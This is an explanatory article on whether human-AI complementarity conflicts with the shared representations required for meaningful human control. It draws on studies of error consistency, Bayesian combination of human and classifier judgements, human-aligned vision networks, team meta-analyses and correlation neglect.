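# Whether human-AI complementarity conflicts with shared representations

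## Complementarity, shared representations and the claim that they conflict

Human-AI complementarity occurs when a person and an AI system perform better together than either would alone. Researchers study it mainly in decisions that either partner could make alone, such as reading an X-ray or estimating the price of a house. Meaningful human control is a separate idea that comes from the ethics of automation. It is the principle that people should stay in control of what an AI system does, and so remain morally responsible for it. In one influential account of such control, the human and the AI should hold shared representations of their task and of each other. A representation is whatever an agent holds in its mind or network about a task, a partner or the surroundings, and uses to judge and predict.

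Complementarity seems to conflict with shared representations because it depends on difference, while sharing suggests sameness. A partner who makes the same mistakes as you can't correct them. The conflict matters most for an overseer, the person or system that must judge what an AI does and correct it if necessary. An overseer must be able to follow the AI to some degree to know when to step in, but one that sees the task exactly as the AI does will miss whatever the AI misses.

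### Where the gains come from

In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) count a team as complementary only if its average error is smaller than both the human's and the AI's when each works alone. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) define complementarity in much the same way in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*. Many experiments compare the team only with the unaided human, which is a much easier test to pass. Hemmer and colleagues note that when the AI is strong, people who have its help usually improve on their own work but still do worse than the AI alone.

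Hemmer and colleagues trace complementarity to differences in information and in capability. People and models may have different information. For example, a radiologist may have talked to the patient, while a model has only the pixels of the scan, and a driving assistant may use laser sensors that the driver cannot read. They also differ in capability, since a network that has learned patterns from a large training set will process the same evidence differently from a person with a lifetime's experience. Hemmer and colleagues ran an experiment on each source. In the first, people valued houses using tabular data and a photograph, with advice from a model that had only the tabular data. In the second, people classified images alongside models whose abilities differed from theirs to varying degrees. Both kinds of difference raised the gain available to teams and the gain they realised, and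 teams outperformed both partners.

A team can still realise much less than the available gain, as a worked example in the same paper shows. Out of 25 cases, the AI gets 13 wrong and the human 15, including 5 that both get wrong. Someone who always picked the right partner would miss only those 5, which is 8 fewer than the AI misses alone. Correcting the other 5 requires the two to work together. Suppose a radiologist suspects a malignant tumour and a model reports no cancer. Both are wrong, but exchanging their reasons may lead them to the correct answer, a benign tumour. In the paper's hypothetical outcome, the team corrects 3 of the 8 cases that only the AI got wrong and 3 of the 5 that both got wrong, but it also gets 2 wrong that the AI alone had right, for a net gain of 4 out of a possible 13.

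### What meaningful human control asks for

Meaningful human control began as a concept in the debate over autonomous weapons. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven later gave it two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons ("tracking"), and at least one person who designs or uses it must have a proper moral and technical understanding of it ("tracing"). Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned these conditions into four properties that engineers can aim at:

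1. The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations within which it ought to operate.
2. Humans and AI agents have "appropriate and mutually compatible representations" of the system and its context.
3. The relevant humans have the ability and authority to control the system, so that they can act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect the AI's actions to those of humans who are aware of their moral responsibility.

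The apparent conflict comes from Property 2. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues define shared representations as those "that are mutually compatible between human and AI agents", which weakens the case for a conflict. Compatible representations may differ, as long as the human and the AI can each predict, interpret and respond to the other well enough for the joint task. They have to cover the tasks, the division of roles, the desired outcomes, the environment, and what each partner can and cannot do.

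The paper's two examples require different kinds of agreement, though. In the first, a driver believes that the automated car has control while the car's software treats the driver as having it, so nobody is driving. This failure doesn't depend on how either of them recognises a pedestrian. In the second, an employer uses an AI to screen video interviews, and the paper calls for job seekers, employers and AI to align on what "competence" means for the job, since qualities such as teamwork and creativity are open to dispute. This is closer to having the same representation than to having compatible ones. If the employer and the model apply different definitions of competence, they are assessing different things, and no interface between them will fix that. But two judges who share a standard of competence may still look for it in different evidence.

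Property 3 is also a reason against sameness between the human and the AI. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues deny that a manager who has final authority over hiring but merely signs off on the AI's recommendations has real control, because control on their account requires a person to have their own judgement.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Under an amendment, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

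### The argument for conflict

The argument that the two demands conflict runs as follows:

1. A human and an AI gain from working together only if they err on different items.
2. They err on different items only if they have different task models. A task model is an agent's way of judging the task itself: which evidence it uses and how it weighs it.
3. Sharing representations makes their task models alike.
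4. So sharing representations removes the gains.

The first two premises are slightly too strong. The tumour example contradicts premise 1, since both partners are wrong about the same case and still gain by talking. Premise 2 leaves out differences in information. Two radiologists with identical training will make mistakes on different patients if only one has read the medical records. A defender of the argument can accept both corrections and say that most gains still come from different ways of judging.

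Premise 3 is harder to repair, and it can fail in two places, the act of sharing and the thing shared. Sharing may mean pooling, in which one partner passes evidence or conclusions to the other for a particular decision, or convergence, in which the partners come to judge alike across tasks through training, imitation or habit. They may share evidence, a task model, a goal or a team model, which is an agent's picture of who knows what, who errs where and who is in charge. Premise 3 is true almost by definition when sharing means convergence on one task model. It needs a separate argument for the other combinations, and it looks false in the case of a driver who has to know whether the car is steering.

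### What difference is worth

Suppose a person and an AI each answer 80% of the items in a yes-or-no task correctly. The best-choice ceiling is the accuracy of an ideal chooser who picks the correct answer whenever either partner has it. If the two err on exactly the same items, the ceiling is 80%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of items, so the ceiling is 96%. In that case the opportunity, the share of items on which the human is right and the AI is wrong, is 16%.

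When the two judges disagree, someone must still choose between their answers. If their errors are independent, both judges are right on 64% of items and they disagree on 32%. Choosing by coin toss would get half of the disagreements right on average, for a total accuracy of 64 + 16 = 80%, the same as either judge alone.

Most real pairs fall somewhere between identical and independent errors. Error correlation is how far two judges are wrong on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. A common measure of it is error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) to compare people with image classifiers. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement beyond chance, to the record of who was right on which item. *LAION-C* (2025), a paper on a test set for vision models, gives the formula as

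$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of items on which the judges are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share to expect from independent judges of the same accuracy. For two 80% judges, $p_e$ = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

| Errors of two judges, each 80% accurate | Both right | One right | Both wrong | κ | Best-choice ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 80% | 0% | 20% | 1 | 80% |
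| Half in common | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.375 | 90% |
| Independent | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0 | 96% |
| None in common | 60% | 40% | 0% | −0.25 | 100% |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) interprets κ as a probability of copying. Two equally accurate judges would show a κ of 0.375 if one of them copied the other on 37.5% of items and judged independently on the rest. The paper also warns that κ still depends partly on accuracy. If exactly one judge is perfect, κ is zero whatever the other does, and the range of possible κ values depends on the gap between the two accuracies. This makes κ harder to interpret when comparing people with a much more accurate AI. *Beyond accuracy* recommends shuffling the items separately for each participant, because people tire and make more errors late in a session, and if they all saw the items in the same order, fatigue alone would make their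 errors look consistent.

People also differ from one another. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group shapes, found κ values from 0.150 to 0.812 for pairs of its ten human observers. *LAION-C* found values of 0.15 to 0.45 between vision models and people on its own images. Hemmer and colleagues' 25-case example looks more favorable to complementarity than these results. Its counts imply a κ of about −0.45, and it has 5 cases that neither partner could solve, where independent errors would have left about 8.

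The table leaves out the chooser. Let $q$ be the share of disagreements that the chooser settles correctly. For the two 80% judges, the accuracy of the pair works out as

$$0.80 + 0.32\,(1-\kappa)\,(q-0.5)$$

so the gain is a product of how different the errors are and how much better than a coin the chooser is. With independent errors and a weak chooser ($q$ = 0.6) the pair reaches 83.2%. With half their errors in common and a better chooser ($q$ = 0.8) it reaches 86%. A pair can therefore become more alike and still do better, provided that whatever made them alike also taught them when to believe each other.

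The chooser matters even more when the partners are unequal. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of items, the person is still right on 80%, and their errors are independent. The ceiling is 99%, but the opportunity has shrunk to 4% of items, compared with 19% on which the AI is right and the person is wrong. Always siding with the AI settles 19 of every 23 disagreements correctly, or about 83%, so the chooser has to do better than that to beat the AI alone.

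### Pooling, convergence and who knows what

Pooling and convergence can look the same in these figures. Suppose two judges have identical task models and each sees half the evidence on every case. Working separately, they err on different cases. Once they pool the evidence, they always give the same answer, so κ is 1 and a chooser gains nothing by picking between them. Yet each may be more accurate, because each judgement rests on all the evidence. How much more accurate depends on how far their evidence already overlapped, which an overlap coefficient can express. On the next case they start with different evidence again, whereas convergence is a lasting change and helps only if the task model the partners arrive at is better than the ones they gave up.

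Pooling conclusions is riskier than pooling evidence. A judge who sees the partner's answer first may adopt it without any new evidence entering the decision, which is the copying that κ measures. If this happens often enough, it becomes a habit, and the pair converges without anyone intending it. *AI's Social Forcefield* (2024) argues that an AI on a team similarly influences how far the human members align with one another, and the paper examines reused words as one sign of this alignment. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of shared errors, though, since two people can use the same terms and disagree about every case.

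Psychologists who study human teams ran into the ambiguity of "shared" long ago. Their term shared mental models refers to expectations about tasks, roles and procedures that team members have in common, and which let an aircrew or a trauma team coordinate without constant talk. Cannon-Bowers and Salas (2001), in *Reflections On Shared Cognition*, asked what such teams share and what "shared" means. Under the first heading they listed knowledge of the specific task, more general knowledge of how to do such work, knowledge of teammates, and attitudes and beliefs. Under the second they separated several senses:

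- Overlapping: members have some knowledge in common and some of their own, as a surgeon and a nurse do.
- Similar or identical: members hold the same thing, which makes most sense for attitudes and beliefs.
- Compatible or complementary: members know different things that lead them to fitting expectations.
- Distributed: the team as a whole covers what the task needs, and no single member does.

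Premise 3 needs the identical sense, and needs it for task knowledge in particular. Property 2 uses the compatible sense.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner's concept of transactive memory goes furthest in the distributed direction. It describes a joint system for storing and retrieving information in which each member knows roughly what the others know in detail. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Erber and Raymond, 1991) tested the idea on 59 dating couples. Some people worked with their partner and others with a stranger from another couple. Each pair studied 64 sentences from seven fields, such as food, history and television, without talking, and then each person wrote down what they remembered. When no one was assigned fields to memorise, real couples recalled 31.4 items between them and strangers 27.6, a difference the paper calls not particularly robust. When the experimenters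 told each person which fields to memorise, strangers recalled more than couples (30.1 items against 23.8). The assigned scheme apparently interfered with the couples' existing division of labour. Couples also agreed more often than strangers about which of them was the expert in a field (5.5 fields out of seven, against 4.0).

The experiment tested recall between people, which differs from judging alongside a machine, but it does show a team model working without a common store of knowledge. The couples were useful to each other because they remembered different things and had some idea who remembered what. In the arithmetic above, a directory of this kind raises $q$ and need not change κ.

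A directory can be wrong, however. Wegner said that members have to maintain it by learning who knows what, assigning new items to someone, and planning retrieval accordingly. *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* separates how accurate members' beliefs about each other's expertise are from how far members share them. A person and an AI might agree completely on who should decide which cases and both be mistaken, and then $q$ falls, perhaps below one half.

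### Positions today

Lu and Yan, in *Syncing Minds and Machines* (2026), argue for more alignment. Their theory of "hybrid cognitive alignment" describes how people and AI systems come to anticipate and adapt to each other through repeated work, along four paths that depend on whether the AI resembles a tool, an assistant, a rigid teammate or a full teammate. In Neuroscience News' *Alignment is the Secret to Human-AI Teamwork*, Yan attributes AI failures at work to people and machines being "not aligned in how they understand tasks, roles and responsibilities". The theory starts from the view that humans and AI represent the world in distinct and complementary ways, and it aims at "functional compatibility", though Yan's remark sounds like premise 3 applied as advice. Lu and Yan mostly want to align the team model, including when human judgement should take precedence. Yan objects that fixing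 the division of labour in advance suits only stable tasks. A sudden market crash, for example, can leave a trading algorithm in a situation it was not built for.

*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for preserving difference. It objects that the usual training methods reward a model for emulating people, or for single answers that people like, and proposes rewarding it for what human and AI achieve together over a whole course of work. It defines the two as complementary at a given step if acting together earns more reward than either would earn acting alone, given their interaction so far. That history matters because an answer that pleases the user now may encourage over-reliance later. The paper is a research agenda that grew out of a workshop with 70 participants, and it does not test the proposal.

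Chen and colleagues want humans and AI to differ only in some respects. Drawing on research on shared mental models and transactive memory (a group's knowledge of who knows what), they suggest that an AI could maintain a shared record of evidence, assumptions and its own limitations. They also cite a finding that human groups dwell on information all members already have and neglect what only one member knows. Learning who knows what is also harder with an AI partner, because people struggle to predict when the system will fail, and explanations have not reliably helped.

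The proposal by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues is probably best described as selective sharing, the view that partners should share some things and keep others apart, though they do not use the phrase. They want designers to decide first which aspects of the situation each agent must represent, and in how much detail. A car may need to represent only a pedestrian's position and path, or also the person's age and intentions. The AI's own task model is the difficult case. The tracing condition requires some human to have a proper technical understanding of the system, and the paper mentions "glass-box" designs that let an operator follow its decisions. An operator can learn how a system weighs evidence without coming to weigh it the same way, but the paper offers no safeguard against the operator adopting the system's weighting.

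## People and image classifiers labelling noisy photographs

Labelling photographs is a convenient test of complementarity because a person and a classifier can label the same picture separately, and researchers can combine their answers afterwards. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, did this with 1,200 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled images. Each photograph belonged to one of 16 categories, such as bear, clock or truck. The researchers made four versions of each photograph, using different strengths of phase noise, which scrambles edges and outlines. The resulting 4,800 pictures were hard for both people and machines. The researchers asked 145 people to label about 200 pictures each and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Every picture received at least six human answers.

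The classifiers paired with people were based on five convolutional neural networks, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s: AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet152 and DenseNet161. Steyvers and colleagues made four versions of each, with retraining on the noisy pictures ranging from none to ten full passes. Some versions were much less accurate than people, but a few versions of VGG-19 and DenseNet161 were more accurate than people on the noisiest pictures. All five networks are old designs, so their accuracies are weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

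People and networks failed on different images. For some images of ovens, boats and birds, at most one of six people gave the right label, while at least four of the five networks did. For some images of cars and cats, all six people were right and highly confident, but at most one network was right.

No participant saw a classifier's answer. The "team" in this study is a statistical model that combines the two sets of answers, so its accuracy shows how well a good statistician could label the pictures using both. The model assumes that each partner, human or classifier, has a hidden score for every label on every picture. The correct label tends to score higher than the other 15, and the partner's strength is the size of that advantage relative to the random spread of the scores. A correlation, ρ, measures how closely the two partners' scores for a label rise and fall together. A classifier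 outputs a probability for all 16 labels, which reveals its scores almost directly. A person gives only one label and a confidence rating, so the statistical model treats the label as a noisy pick of the highest score and the rating as a rough sign of how high that score was. It estimates all these quantities from pictures with known answers, then infers the most probable label for the rest.

| Pair | Estimated ρ at the lowest noise level | ρ used to predict where gains occur |
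|---|---|---|
| Human and AI | about 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Two humans | about 0.7 | 0.62 |
| Two AI classifiers | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.71 |

These values describe hidden scores, so they are not comparable with κ. But they show that a person and a network had less in common than two people or two networks did.

Much of the benefit came from using both partners' confidence and correcting for the labels each tended to confuse. When the calculation used only the two labels, human-AI pairs averaged 89.5% correct at the lowest noise level and 63.6% at the highest. Adding the confidence and the correction raised these averages to 93.3% and 74.8%. The networks' confidence helped most, probably because it covered every label, while the person's covered only one. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* later adapted the method to pair people with language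 models, using the probability a model assigns to a text to measure its confidence.

### How weak a partner can be and still help

Steyvers and colleagues count a human-AI pair as complementary when it beats both a pair of humans and a pair of classifiers. This is generally harder than beating the better partner alone, because two people combined in the same way also outperform one. If both partners' scores have the same spread, their formula for a pair can be rearranged as

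$$r^2 = s_1^2 + \frac{(s_2 - \rho s_1)^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $s_1$ is the strength of the stronger partner and $s_2$ that of the weaker. The pair's accuracy rises with $r$, and the second term is what the weaker partner adds.

If a person labels 80% of the pictures correctly, the formula and the correlations in the table's right-hand column imply that a classifier must be right on more than about 63% to be a better partner than a second person. If the classifier's scores were uncorrelated with the person's, about 35% would be enough. If they were as correlated as two people's scores, the classifier would have to match the person's 80%, except in an odd case at very low accuracy. If the classifier is the one with 80% accuracy, a person needs about 57% to be a better partner than a second classifier.

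These figures assume an ideal combiner, but the experiment showed the same pattern. Across 320 comparisons, human-AI pairs performed best only when the two partners were fairly close in accuracy. The weakest hybrid, a person with AlexNet, did not always beat two people. Still, pairing a person with a less accurate classifier could work better than pairing two people, and pairing a classifier with a less accurate person could work better than pairing two classifiers.

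The odd case arises because the second term of the formula is zero when $s_2 = \rho s_1$ and grows again as $s_2$ falls further. For the person who gets 80% right and a correlation of 0.33, the term is zero for a classifier that gets about 23% right, where guessing would get 6%. An even weaker classifier is most useful if its score is subtracted, because the score mostly reflects the error it shares with the person. This is why Steyvers and colleagues find that a higher correlation can help when the partners are very unequal. People seem unlikely to use a human adviser this way, and for partners of similar strength a higher correlation always makes the combination worse.

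### Training networks on human similarity judgements

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be accurate and as independent as possible of human judgement. They point out that this conflicts with the aim of building models that mimic how people see. If they are right, training a network to organise images as people do should make it a worse partner, unless the training also makes it more accurate.

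Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, trained such networks. They started from the observation that vision models capture fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, better than broad ones. A standard network may place a lizard close to plants and fruits with a similar colour or texture, whereas people group it with other animals. The training had three steps:

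1. The researchers took a large existing vision model as a "teacher" and adjusted its representations to predict human answers to an odd-one-out task, in which people see three objects and pick the one that fits least. The adjusted teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of these choices, up from 44.2%. Disagreement among people themselves puts the ceiling at about 66.7%.
2. They used this teacher to answer the same kind of question about ten million sets of three ImageNet images, and recorded how probable it found each answer.
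3. They trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

Training brought the networks much closer to people's judgements. On a new set of judgements from 473 participants, the original networks agreed with the majority choice on 35% to 57% of the triplets that compared broadly different things. After training they agreed on 66% to 69%, which is more than individual participants agreed with one another (62%). The networks' uncertainty was almost unrelated to how long people took over these triplets before training, but the correlation was about 0.5 afterwards. For some networks, part of the change came from copying a bigger model. One standard classifier rose from 36% to 56% when it learned from a teacher that had not been adjusted using the human judgements, and to 68% with the adjusted teacher.

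Accuracy mostly improved as well. When the networks learned a new set of categories from one labelled example each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. The networks were also more accurate when the test images came from different subtypes than the training images, such as poodles after training on Dalmatians. On six variants of the ImageNet test, accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points on average. The largest average gain, 5.6 points, was on a collection of natural photographs that people tend to classify correctly but models tend to get wrong. Results on corrupted images and on sketches or sculptures were mixed, with small average gains but slight losses for one family of models.

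The evidence that the retrained networks became more like people concerns their similarity choices and uncertainty. It does not settle whether they mislabel the same photographs as people, since two judges can agree that a lizard resembles a snake and still disagree about whether a blurred shape is a lizard. The networks' gain on photographs that people find easy suggests that their errors may have become more like people's, which would leave people fewer mistakes to correct.

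That need not be a loss. If the AI in the previous section's pair of independent 80% judges learns to answer correctly a quarter of the items that only the human had right, its accuracy rises to 84% and the opportunity falls from 16% to 12%, but the best-choice ceiling stays at 96%. The team then depends less on someone choosing well between the two answers. The change would be harmful if the network acquired human mistakes on items it used to get right, because that would lower the ceiling. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is full of flaws and that perfect alignment with it may not always be desirable. They also found that networks with different kinds of training became much more alike after retraining, so a group of retrained networks may offer fewer independent opinions.

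No published study appears to have measured whether people label images more accurately alongside one of these retrained networks than alongside its original. The closest test is an earlier one on a smaller scale. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained a network both to classify images correctly and to place images close together when people judged them similar. They then used it to help laypeople tell butterflies from moths and healthy chest X-rays from ones showing pneumonia. For each test image, the network selected the most similar labelled example from each category, and participants saw these examples but not the network's own answer.

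| Source of the examples | Butterfly or moth | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on labels and human similarity | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Network trained on labels alone | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random choice | 77.5% | 65.9% |

*Accuracy of people using the examples, from Liu and colleagues.*

Examples from the ordinary network were worse than random ones for the insects and no better for the X-rays. The network classified images very well, but its similarity measure did not help people. Aligning that measure with people's own judgments of similarity let them use what the network had learned. This did not produce complementarity, since ordinary classifiers working alone scored 97.5% and 97.3%.

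People's accuracy came closest to the network's when Liu and colleagues showed them the nearest example from the category the network predicted and the most distant example from the other category. It reached 97.8% on the insects, about level with the network. But this pairing steers people towards the network's answer, and Liu and colleagues do not recommend it in practice. They also warn against using one network to predict and a second, more human-like one to find supporting examples. Those examples might convince an overseer, but they would have no connection to how the first network reached its prediction, so the overseer would learn nothing about the system from them.

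In a simulation in the same paper, aligning the network with a person's sense of similarity helped only when that person already judged similarity partly by features relevant to the task. The task was to tell apart two invented insects that differed only in head and body size. For a simulated person who judged similarity by all four visible features, examples from the human-compatible network raised accuracy from 92.9% to 100%. For one who used only the two irrelevant features, tail length and texture, accuracy was about 76% with either network.

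*Toward Complementary Intelligence* proposes to make this kind of alignment part of a general programme. It distinguishes "cognitive AI", which models how people perceive, learn and decide, from "machine AI", which gets its performance from large-scale optimisation on data. It describes four ways to join them: aligning human and machine representations, having machine AI translate goals into a form that cognitive AI can use, having cognitive AI train machine AI with human-like data, and letting the two adapt to each other over time. The stated aim is AI that complements human thinking, but training on human-like data could cause the convergence that Steyvers and colleagues advise against. A safer use of a cognitive model would be to help a machine predict what a particular person will overlook or misunderstand, which would improve the machine's team model without changing how it judges the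 task.

### What human-AI teams achieve in experiments

In most practical settings, a person sees the AI's output and decides how to use it, rather than a statistician combining the two answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experimental studies of people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with a difference of −0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

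This reversal does not follow from Steyvers and colleagues' formula, in which an ideal combiner never does worse than the stronger partner, whether that is the person or the AI. It probably arises from how people choose between their own answer and the AI's. In the previous section's example of a 95% judge and an 80% judge with independent errors, siding with the stronger judge settles about 83% of disagreements correctly. When the person is stronger, that means trusting yourself unless you have a good reason not to, which most people find easy. When the AI is stronger, the same habit gets about 83% of disagreements wrong. The meta-analysis did not test this explanation, and the studies in which people were better may also differ from the rest in other ways.

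*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a larger analysis by the same researchers, restricted to generative AI. AI agents found, screened and coded the studies, which yielded 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, compared with 370 effect sizes in the 2024 analysis. People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.53, compared with 0.64 in 2024), but they again did worse than the better of the two partners alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second result rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments had measured the AI alone. The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that newer AI has not by itself solved the problem.

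Teams did better relative to the stronger partner working alone when the human and the AI divided the labour, for example by handling different subtasks. This fits the idea that partners gain from doing different things, but Vaccaro and colleagues describe the finding as exploratory because experiments with divided labour may have differed in other ways. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one application. The researchers checked the agents' work on 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

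### Beating the better answer on every case

Both meta-analyses compare the team with whichever partner does better on average. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proposes a stricter standard that compares the team's answer with the better of the available answers on each case. When answers are either right or wrong, this standard is the best-choice ceiling, which a team that always adopts one partner's answer can equal but never beat. Ferrario therefore doesn't count perfect reliance as complementarity, though it would be a clear success by the usual definition. He argues that the stricter standard suits work such as medical diagnosis, because a good average doesn't help a patient who is misdiagnosed.

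Ferrario proves that teams can meet this standard in regression, where the answer is a quantity, but that under certain conditions they can't in classification. Suppose a house is worth £300,000, and a person values it at £330,000 and an AI at £285,000. An average that gives the AI two-thirds of the weight is £300,000, which is better than either estimate. If they instead say £330,000 and £310,000, no figure between the two is better than £310,000. A team therefore needs the truth to lie between the partners' estimates in enough cases, and it needs a single weight that works across all of them. Partners who have come to judge alike will more often err on the same side, and averaging can't improve on the better estimate when they do.

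In yes-or-no classification, the truth never lies between two estimates. If a person gives a 70% chance that a picture shows a dog and an AI gives 80%, the truth is either 100% or 0%. Any estimate between theirs is worse than the AI's if there is a dog and worse than the person's if there isn't. Besides the case-by-case benchmark, the proof requires that the combined probability stay between the partners' probabilities and that the scoring rule never penalise a team for putting more probability on the truth. Most common scoring rules meet this last condition. Ferrario obtains a similar result for more than two categories under cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for probabilities.

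The theorem's impossibility result does not apply if a team may be more confident than either partner. If one partner gives a 70% probability that there is a dog and the other gives 80%, treating these as independent evidence and starting from even odds gives odds of 7 to 3 times 4 to 1, or a probability of about 90%. This is more accurate than either partner's estimate if there is a dog, and less accurate than both if there isn't. Steyvers and colleagues' gains do not contradict the theorem, because their model can also become more confident than either partner and because they measured average accuracy. But the extra confidence is justified only to the extent that the partners' judgements are independent, which is why their model has to estimate ρ. If the person and the AI rely on the same misleading cue, multiplying their odds counts that cue twice.

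## A doctor and an AI that read partly the same evidence

If a radiologist and a diagnostic model both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate observations would be. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models a person who sees an AI's recommendation and then makes the final decision. In the model, the benefit depends on how much of the AI's evidence the person already had. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) had already simulated people and machines with partly overlapping information. Amin and colleagues add an account of how a person may misjudge the overlap.

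### A pool of cues

The model has one unknown quantity, such as the severity of a disease, and a large pool of cues about it. A cue is a piece of evidence that equals the true value plus its own random error. The doctor and the AI each see some of the cues and average the ones they see. The AI passes only its average to the doctor. A more capable AI is one that uses more cues.

The overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's cues that the doctor already has:

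$$\lambda = \frac{\text{number of cues that both hold}}{\text{number of cues that the AI holds}}$$

The AI's knowledge is all new to the doctor at λ = 0 and all familiar to her at λ = 1. λ doesn't measure how much of the doctor's knowledge the AI has. If the doctor has twenty cues and the AI has only two of them, λ is 1 even though the AI lacks the other eighteen.

A cue is also narrower than a source of evidence. Two readers of the same X-ray may draw different cues from it. For example, one may notice the outline of the heart and the other a faint texture in the lung. So the model can represent partners who differ in capability as well as those who differ in information.

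### What the AI adds

Amin and colleagues define the value of a signal as how much it would reduce expected loss if someone used it perfectly. For a doctor who already has her own evidence, the AI's usefulness depends on its marginal value, which is the value of both signals together minus the value of hers alone. An AI that extracts the same cues from an X-ray as an expert could help a novice greatly but have almost no marginal value for the expert.

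The marginal value can also be much larger than the AI's value on its own. Suppose a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. The odds of disease start at 1 to 999, and a flag multiplies them by 70. One flag gives odds of 70 to 999, a probability of only 6.5%. Two independent flags give 4,900 to 999, or 83.1%. If doctors treat only patients who probably have the disease, neither flag could lead to treatment by itself, so the AI would look almost useless if tested alone. The two flags together could lead to treatment.

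This result holds only if the flags are independent given the patient's true condition. If both partners always respond to the same feature of the image, the second flag adds nothing and the probability of disease stays at 6.5%. A doctor who assumed the flags were independent would believe it was 83.1%, and about 93% of the patients she treated on that basis would not have the disease.

### Four cues each

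A small example separates the effects of overlap, pooling and misunderstanding. The precision of a piece of evidence is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The precisions of independent pieces of evidence add up, and the expected squared error of the best estimate is 1 divided by the total. In this example, the prior knowledge and each cue have a precision of 1. The doctor and the AI each have four cues, two of which they share, so λ is 0.5 and there are six distinct cues.

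| What the doctor uses | Total precision | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Her own four cues | 1 + 4 | 0.200 |
| Her cues and the AI's average, combined optimally | 1 + 4 + 4/3 | 0.158 |
| All six distinct cues | 1 + 6 | 0.143 |
| Eight distinct cues, had there been no overlap | 1 + 8 | 0.111 |

The 4/3 in the second row comes from Amin and colleagues' formula for the precision that the AI's average adds:

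$$\tilde\tau = \frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{1/\tau_A - \lambda^2/\tau_H}$$

Here $\tau_A$ and $\tau_H$ are the precisions of the AI's and the doctor's evidence, both 4. The AI's two new cues have a combined precision of 2, but the doctor receives them averaged with two she already has and can't fully separate them. If she knew which of her cues the AI had used and remembered their values, she could subtract them from the AI's average and reach 0.143.

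In this example, the two cues that the doctor and the AI have in common from the start raise the lowest achievable error from 0.111 to 0.143. Pooling their different evidence cuts the doctor's error from 0.200 to 0.143, even though she and the AI would then give identical answers. The loss here comes entirely from what they had in common before they shared anything, whereas the argument for conflict attributes it to sharing.

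The doctor also has to know which evidence she shares with the AI. Suppose the AI's only cue is one of her four. If she knows this, she ignores the AI and her error stays at 0.200. If she mistakes the cue for new evidence, she gives it double weight and her error rises to 0.222. She calculates that it has fallen to 0.167, so the advice has made her less accurate and more confident.

### Correlation neglect

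Psychologists and economists call this mistake correlation neglect, which means treating pieces of evidence as independent when they partly repeat one another. The doctor in Amin and colleagues' model knows exactly how accurate she and the AI each are, and her only mistake is to think their errors are unrelated.

Amin and colleagues prove that, under common measures of loss such as squared error, the benefit of assistance equals the AI's marginal value minus a penalty for misusing it. Correlation neglect does the most damage when the AI adds little new information. When the AI has one cue that the doctor already knows, its marginal value is zero and the penalty is 0.022. When the doctor and the AI have four cues each and share two of them, the marginal value is 0.042 and the penalty is less than 0.003, so a doctor who neglects the overlap still reaches an error of 0.160.

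Their formula for the error of such a doctor can be written as

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{2s}{T^2}$$

where $s$ is the precision of the shared cues and $T$ is the total precision she believes she has, with the shared cues counted twice. Comparing this with the error of the doctor alone and of the AI alone produces three patterns as the AI improves. The table applies their thresholds to the doctor with four cues.

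| Overlap | Doctor alone is best | Doctor with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (λ = 0.25) | Never | Until the AI has 10.7 cues | Above 10.7 cues |
| Intermediate (λ = 0.75) | Until the AI has 2.5 cues | From 2.5 to 4.6 cues | Above 4.6 cues |
| High (λ = 0.95) | Until the AI has 4 cues | Never | Above 4 cues |

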